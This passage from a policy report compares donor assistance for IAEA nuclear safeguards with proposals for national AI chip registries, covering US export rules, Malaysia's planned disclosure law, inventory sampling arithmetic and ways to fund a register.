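The latest safeguards statement, for 2025, went to the board in June 2026. Publication is not automatic, and the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna (2026) asked in its remarks to the board, *Agenda item 5(c)*, for the statement and its background document to be made public.

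### What remains confidential

The IAEA has many records of everyday safeguards work, and these would best test the recipients' accounts. The agency reports that it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024. Its staff know which states send reports late, which reports contain mistakes, and where inspectors' findings differ from the records.

| Evidence | Public for each state? | What it can show about assistance |
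|---|---|---|
| Agreements and protocols in force | Yes | Whether the state has accepted a legal duty |
| National laws | Usually | Whether operators must keep accounts |
| The IAEA's yearly conclusion | In the safeguards statement, once released | Little, because politics, war and access also affect it |
| Late or incorrect reports | No | Whether the authority does its regular work |
| Findings of advisory missions | No, unless the state releases them | What was weak when the team visited |
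| Progress against COMPASS indicators | No, the quarterly reviews are internal | Whether the state carried out its workplan |

Even inside the IAEA, the advisory missions provide little evidence of change over time. By December 2021 there had been 24 missions in 23 countries, so only one country had had a second mission. A second mission a few years after COMPASS ended could use the same criteria as the first and show which weaknesses remained. The state would have to request it, but donors could offer to pay for it when they agree the original workplan.

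Tajikistan is an example of the progress a second mission might find. After its advisory mission and a national course in 2018, the country began running courses for its neighbours. Its authority has probably learned the subject if it can teach it, but this account comes from an IAEA magazine article and does not cover the quality of Tajikistan's own reports.

The IAEA could publish results for a group of states without disclosing any one state's record. It could report what share of the seven pilot states' reports arrived on time in the year before COMPASS, the year COMPASS ended and three years later, with the same figures for similar states that received no help. With only seven states in the group, a well-informed diplomat might still guess which one had done badly, so the agency would need the governments' consent.

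It would also have to publish rates rather than totals, because many of the states that want help are about to build new facilities. Suppose an authority sends four reports a year and two are late. It then opens a reactor and sends 60 a year, six of them late. The number of late reports has tripled, but the share has fallen from 50% to 10%, so the authority's performance has improved even though its job has become much harder.

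## What assistance for compute accounting would need

Donors who help with nuclear accounting work with governments that already have a duty to keep accounts, which the IAEA inspects. No treaty obliges a country that hosts AI data centres to know how many AI chips it has, and no international inspectorate checks its figures against the machines. A compute registry, meaning a national record of AI chips, their owners and locations, and changes to any of these, would therefore need a legal basis and a purpose before training or software could do much good.

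### What exists at the end of 2026

The United States controls exports of the most advanced AI chips, which are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Since 19 November 2026, a new Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule has required exporters to get a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. Shipments to US-headquartered recipients in the first five countries are exempt if the exporter reports them every month. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report must give the companies involved and their parent companies, the destination and end users, the product, its computing power, the quantity and the date.

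These reports resemble the ones that states send the IAEA when nuclear material arrives or leaves. But the exporter sends these reports to Washington, so the host country may never see them. The reports do not have to include serial numbers. They also cover only transactions, so they do not show whether the chips are still in the building a year later.

The rule also covers renting, because a Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia without importing any. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers have to obtain information about the data centre's customers, so a register of locations alone would not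 satisfy the rule. If the data centre cannot provide this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier first resolves the doubt, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by directing the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

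Nvidia announced on 30 November that it will require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software. A program on each server sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the two newest generations of chips can also prove their identity cryptographically, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but it has not said when the requirement will apply.

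Malaysia wants its own compute accounts. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. By then, 55 of 117 approved data centre projects were operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The government expects to present a bill to parliament in 2027. The disclosure requirement would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to a written reply from Johari reported in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

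| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it would record | Who would receive the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US monthly export reports | In force | Shipments to US-headquartered recipients in five countries | US government |
| Chip Security Act | Bill before Congress | Location or inventory of exported chips | Not settled |
| Fleet Intelligence | Company requirement, start date not announced | Identity, location and condition of Nvidia chips | Nvidia and the operator |
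| Malaysian disclosure law | Planned for 2027 | Controlled GPUs, electricity use, operators and sites | Malaysian government |
| International chip registry | Proposal | Owners, locations and transfers | A central or international body |

Researchers have proposed several versions of the last item. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that owners register their chips with a central regulator, with an update required at each sale. It also proposes a registry of data centres, possibly starting at one megawatt, or about 1,000 H100s. It rates both as highly feasible in less than a year. That may be realistic for the software, but Russia took about six years after starting work on its nuclear database to get even a yearly summary from every civilian organisation.

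*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes adding customs inspections and audits by certified outside firms. It also acknowledges that countries with weak regulators may need money or technical support. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, a forum post, suggests a non-profit international body to keep the register. None of these proposals has the force of INFCIRC/153.

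There is little evidence on donor help, but Malaysia has made something close to a request. On 1 December Johari told parliament that his government had asked the United States which companies were importing Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysia was asking for data rather than training or money, and the request should be easy to meet, since exporters' monthly reports and licence applications probably contain much of it.

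### How chips differ from nuclear material

Chips are easier to count than most nuclear material. A plant that processes uranium powder has to weigh and sample it, and every measurement has some error. Once a worker mixes two batches of powder, they can't be told apart. Each chip can have its own serial number, so an authority can check the stock against a register chip by chip. It can also start the register from the factory's records. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities made chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which compares a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy.

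But chips are harder to track after they leave the factory. They emit no radiation, so the border detectors that might find plutonium cannot find them. Manufacturers make millions every year, and one person can carry several. Owners sell them, technicians swap faulty ones for spares, and data centres replace whole generations after a few years. Plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years, so an old inventory of it is still useful, but if operators replace a fifth of their original chips each year, a five-year-old list of chips may contain none still in use.

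Smugglers can also move chips quickly. US prosecutors allege that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). If that happened just after a yearly inventory, the next inventory would be almost a year away. A chip register therefore needs prompt reports of movements more than a small uranium store does.

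Private companies hold most of the records, and often no single company has them all. In a colocation centre, one firm provides the building and power while its tenants bring their own servers. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in The Jakarta Post, says the building's operator may know little about who uses the computing power. Most operators also have confidentiality agreements with their clients. A chip authority may therefore have to ask the operator, a tenant and the tenant's customers for information, whereas a nuclear authority usually knows which organisation is responsible for a storeroom.

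Electricity data can show that a supposedly busy data centre is nearly idle, but it cannot show exactly how many chips the centre has. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives a rated power of 700 watts for an H100 and 1,000 watts for a newer B200, so ten megawatts of chip power could mean about 14,300 H100s or 10,000 B200s. The real number is even less certain, because chips rarely draw exactly their rated power and the rest of the building uses electricity too.

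The purpose of the accounts also matters. US export controls are mainly meant to stop companies from diverting or renting out chips, and they treat the host government as a possible partner. In this they resemble the American programme against nuclear theft in Russia. An international agreement to limit AI development would also have to detect governments that cheated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes sharing inventories and sending inspectors partly to guard against secret state projects. A national register could serve both purposes, but only the agreement would require the state to use it to convince foreign inspectors of its own honesty.

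### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Some critics think the comparison fails because AI is software. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the IAEA can hold states to account because its inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material, while AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent to count or detect. This is a strong objection to an "IAEA for AI" that would certify what models can do, but a much weaker one to a chip register, which would not assess models. A 2023 study by Baker, reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), concludes that verification might be manageable if it focused on hardware and researchers developed the methods in advance.

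But even a perfect register would not show what anyone had trained on the chips. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can run copies on different hardware, a problem with no direct parallel in nuclear accounting. A register's usefulness therefore depends on how far advanced AI continues to need large numbers of advanced chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which wants governments to treat these chips like enriched uranium, argues that computing power is the dominant factor in AI performance. If developers learned to do the same work with far fewer chips, accounts of large data centres would reveal less.

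Another objection is that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI as they did about those of nuclear weapons when they founded the IAEA in 1957. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA's first safeguards guidelines covered only research and small power reactors, and suggests that an AI agency could also grow in stages. This is a good argument for starting with a small register, but nuclear safeguards depended for their later growth on a treaty that made them compulsory for most states.

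In *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the American technology trade group ITI argues that compulsory tracking would make foreign customers distrust American chips and look for alternatives. ITI's members have a commercial interest because they sell those chips and services. But the concern is reasonable, since a government may not want a foreign power to know where all its computers are. A register that the host country runs under its own law would partly address this concern, provided that the donor did not receive a copy of everything.

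### Why a state would keep the accounts

Training and free software do not give a government a reason to keep accounts. At present the main reason may be access to chips. When BIS considers a licence for one of the five countries, it looks at how effective that country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. A reliable register might therefore make licences easier to get, although BIS has not promised this.

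Designing a register only around this incentive would be risky, because US policy has changed quickly. In 2024 BIS created a scheme for approving foreign data centres that could include assurances from the host government, on-site reviews and reporting. The November 2026 rule removed that scheme and rescinded a broader set of chip controls that the previous administration had published in January 2025 and that the government never enforced. A country that had built an office to satisfy either policy would have needed another use for it in less than three years.

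The access could also be part of a bargain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises states a share in peaceful nuclear technology if they accept safeguards, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses a similar exchange for AI. It quotes a 2024 proposal for long-term technical and financial support to help countries in the Global South build and run their own AI computing infrastructure. A donor could combine that support with help accounting for the chips. Benin brought its nuclear safeguards agreement into force largely because it wanted radiotherapy, so a similar benefit might persuade more governments than a course on reporting would.

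Host states may have uses for the data too. Malaysia intends to charge data centres for electricity capacity that they reserve but don't use, and a record of which chips have arrived would help it plan the power supply. Russia's nuclear database probably lasted partly because Russia needed it for agreements with several other countries. Similarly, a chip register would be more likely to last if the energy and customs authorities used it every month, even when no foreign government asked for it.

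### A balance of 100,000 chips

Take an invented country whose register lists 80,000 AI chips on 1 January. Its data centres receive 25,000 more during the year and remove 5,000. The books should then show

80,000 + 25,000 − 5,000 = 100,000 chips.

At the end of December, operators count 99,400 chips, 600 fewer than the records show. In a uranium plant, measurement error might explain such a small difference, but it cannot here because chips are counted, not weighed. Either the chips are somewhere else or someone has made a mistake in the count or the records.

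Suppose 380 of the 600 are at a repair centre abroad, 140 were scrapped without a report, and 50 serial numbers had been entered twice. The authority knows the serial numbers and last owners of the remaining 30, so it can question those companies, check customs records and ask the manufacturer whether any of the chips has come back for repair. It should also correct the books and find out why nobody reported the 140 scrapped chips. If it only writes off the difference, a similar gap will probably appear next year.

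A balance that compares only totals can miss a serious diversion. If a tenant sends 1,000 new chips abroad and puts 1,000 old ones in their places, the total stays the same, but the country has lost most of the new chips' computing power. The authority therefore has to compare serial numbers and models as well as totals.

### How many chips to check

The authority does not have to repeat the whole count. It can choose some chips from the register at random and send inspectors to see whether they are there. Let N be the number of chips in the register, d the number missing and n the number that inspectors check. Each missing chip has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so it escapes with a chance of 1 − n/N. The chance that all the missing chips escape, called β, is then roughly

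β ≈ (1 − n/N)^d.

Solving this for n gives

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d)).

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing and the authority accepts a 5% chance of not noticing any of them, then

n ≈ 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) ≈ 300.

Checking 300 chips, or 0.3% of the stock, is therefore enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one that is missing. The check will not show how many others are missing, so finding even one missing chip should lead to a larger inspection. In the invented country, if operators had hidden the 600 missing chips by reporting a full count, a sample of 300 would have about an 84% chance of including at least one of them.

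Smaller losses take more checks to find. Detecting the loss of 100 chips with the same confidence would take about 2,950 checks. The authority has to decide how large a loss matters, as the IAEA did with its "significant quantity" of plutonium. One possible starting point is the US limit on renting, equivalent to about 750 H100s. Detecting a loss of that size would take about 400 checks. But BIS did not set that limit to measure how many chips a country could safely lose.

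The formula assumes that inspectors choose the chips at random. Inspectors would do better to check one chip in each of 300 randomly chosen servers than to check all 304 chips in 38 eight-chip servers, although the second method takes less walking. Smugglers may take whole servers, in which case the 1,000 missing chips would come from only 125 of the country's 12,500 servers. The chance that a random choice of 38 servers includes at least one of those 125 would then fall to about 32%.

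They should also announce the selection only when they arrive. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the March 2026 version of the bill for describing its on-site audits as "periodic" without requiring them to be random or at short notice. The warning is right, because an operator who knows the date and the serial numbers can borrow the missing chips for a day. However, Rehman has no legal training, and officials could still make the audits random.

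The other assumption is that inspectors recognise a missing or substituted chip when they check it. According to Exame, the US prosecutors also allege that smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors. If inspectors recognised a replica only half the time, they would need about 600 checks instead of 300. If they never recognised one, no sample would be large enough. Inspectors should therefore read a chip's identity electronically instead of relying on the label on its case, and use the cryptographic check where the chip has one.

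Inspectors cannot find unregistered chips by sampling from the register, however good the sample is. They also need to choose some servers on the data centre floor and check that they are in the register. The IAEA faced a larger version of this problem in Iraq.

### The help, in order

Experience with nuclear assistance suggests eight kinds of help and a rough order for providing them. Every step relies on an inference from nuclear programmes to chips, which is safer for some steps than for others.

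**Legal authority and access** should come first, because without a national law operators can refuse to cooperate, as they can in nuclear accounting. Malaysia already has a similar problem with chips. Its trade minister said he could not see which law would allow an investigation of a company accused of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese users, if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). A chip law should require both the chips' owner and the building's operator to report, so that the authority can compare their answers. It should also allow unannounced inspections, protect commercial secrets and set penalties.

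New laws can take many years, as Malaysia's revised nuclear act did. A government could start sooner by adding reporting conditions to data centre approvals or electricity contracts, if existing law allows it. This approach is plausible because Malaysia's nuclear department worked on licence conditions years before the new act, but nobody has published how effective those conditions were.

**A named office with funded posts** is the next requirement. In Malaysia, the trade ministry, the digital ministry, customs and the police share responsibility for chips. One of them, or a new body, should keep the register. Preferably, it should not be the body that attracts data centre investment, because that body would be collecting evidence that could count against the investments it had won. Russia's atomic energy ministry had a similar conflict of interest when it took over the nuclear database.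 The host government should pay the salaries from the beginning. The office also needs at least one deputy who can do the work, since one resignation in Sri Lanka stalled safeguards legislation for several years. The need for a deputy is one of the safer inferences from nuclear safeguards, because staff leave small offices whatever they are counting.

**The first report should be simple.** Each site could report once a year how many chips of each model it has, who owns them and who operates them. Russia achieved national coverage with yearly summaries after most enterprises had failed to manage detailed reporting. The chip office could start this way too, then add movements after six months and serial numbers after a year. This may be too cautious, because large operators probably already keep lists of serial numbers for repairs and warranties. The office should ask them before designing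 the form.

**Shared software** would save each country from building its own. A list of 100,000 chips fits easily on a laptop, so the difficult part is agreeing on the format and keeping the software secure and up to date. Some American-funded accounting systems for Russian enterprises were incompatible with the national database, so a donor should publish the format before paying for any local system, and let operators export their existing records into it. Fleet Intelligence could supply some of the data, but it covers only Nvidia's chips, and the authority would need a way to continue if Nvidia withdrew it. The seven things that American teams looked for at Russian sites, including known costs and a maintenance plan, apply to software as well as scales and cameras.

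**Physical checks** should begin in the first year. Russia's large nuclear sites entered old Soviet figures in the new database and, more than a decade later, had still not measured their stocks properly. The authority running a chip register could repeat this mistake by accepting every company's first list without checking it. Sampling would keep the work manageable. If two inspectors can find and identify 30 chips a day, a sample of 300 would take them ten working days, plus travel. A donor could lend equipment for the first inspections, but it should also help the authority write a procedure for missing chips, because otherwise nobody may follow up on the problems inspectors find.

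**Mentoring** should cover at least two complete reporting cycles. The mentor might lead the first inspection, watch the second, and review the office's work on discrepancies in between. The case for mentoring is weaker than the case for a law. EU auditors found that few training activities continued after their projects ended, but they did not test whether mentoring would have lasted longer, and the IAEA has published no evaluation of COMPASS. COMPASS's workplans and partner states are still a useful model. Mentors would be hard to find, since probably few people have run a national chip register. Nuclear accountants could teach officials how to close a balance, while customs investigators and data centre technicians could teach the other skills.

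**A dated handover of costs** belongs in the first agreement. Suppose that running the register costs $500,000 a year. The donor could pay 80% in the first year, then 60%, 40% and 20%, and nothing in the fifth:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | $400,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Host state | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |

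The host would have to pay salaries from the first year, so an office with higher staff costs would need a different split. The dates matter more than the percentages. American planners expected to hand over nuclear sites in Russia by 2018, but cooperation collapsed in 2014. A chip programme could end just as suddenly after a trade dispute, so the agreement should also name the few tasks the host must be able to do alone from the second year.

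**A check some years later** would show whether the assistance had lasted. The donor should set aside money for it at the start, because a finished project has no budget for a visit. Two or three years after the last payment, an outside team could ask for the latest balance, check a random sample of chips and see who still works in the office. The EU's programmes rarely collected such information. Since most of the original chips may be gone by then, the team would mainly test whether the office had kept up with new ones, which is a better test than whether a donated instrument still works.

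### Who could pay

The United States has the strongest immediate interest in where American chips go, and it has the information that Malaysia has asked for. It could pay for a register through a programme like INSEP. But it would have reasons to favour the parts of the register that help it enforce its own rules, such as checks on Chinese customers, over those that help the host plan its electricity supply. Host governments may suspect that the donor wants commercial or intelligence information. An agreement could reduce both problems by leaving the full register with the host and specifying which data the donor may see.

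American policy already offers a possible channel for this assistance. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose exports of complete AI packages, including chips and software, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Such a package could include help with a register, which would put the help where new data centres are being built. But the same companies would then be selling the equipment and helping to design the checks on it.

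Chip makers have money and know their products better than any regulator. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery. But a seller that finds a large diversion may lose a customer and invite an investigation of itself. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that US and Singaporean authorities are investigating over suspected chip diversion, illustrates this problem. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended its dealings with Megaspeed and said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and the count may be accurate, but an outside authority would have to be able to repeat it.

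Commercial interests also affect what companies say about the technology. The US Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". A congressman who supports the bill says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Six firms that make tracking technology endorsed the bill, according to a machine-written summary, OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026). They could profit if it passed. A donor should get independent advice before choosing a product from any of these companies.

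Operators could fund the register through a compulsory fee. In the invented country, $5 per chip each year would raise $500,000, enough to cover the whole register. An advanced AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so few operators would notice the fee. A nuclear authority in a poor country may lack this source of money because it oversees only one research reactor, which has no income. The fee should be set by law and go to the authority whatever its inspectors find. If contributions were voluntary, the authority might hesitate to inspect its largest contributor.

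A fee would raise nothing until the law is in force, and very little in a country with only a few thousand chips. Several governments could cover these gaps through a common fund, with rules that prevent any one of them from choosing the inspectors or closing an inconvenient case. The fund would still depend on voluntary contributions, as COMPASS does. It would be best spent on legal drafting, shared software and the first inspections, and later on the outside check, while fees and the national budget pay for the permanent staff.
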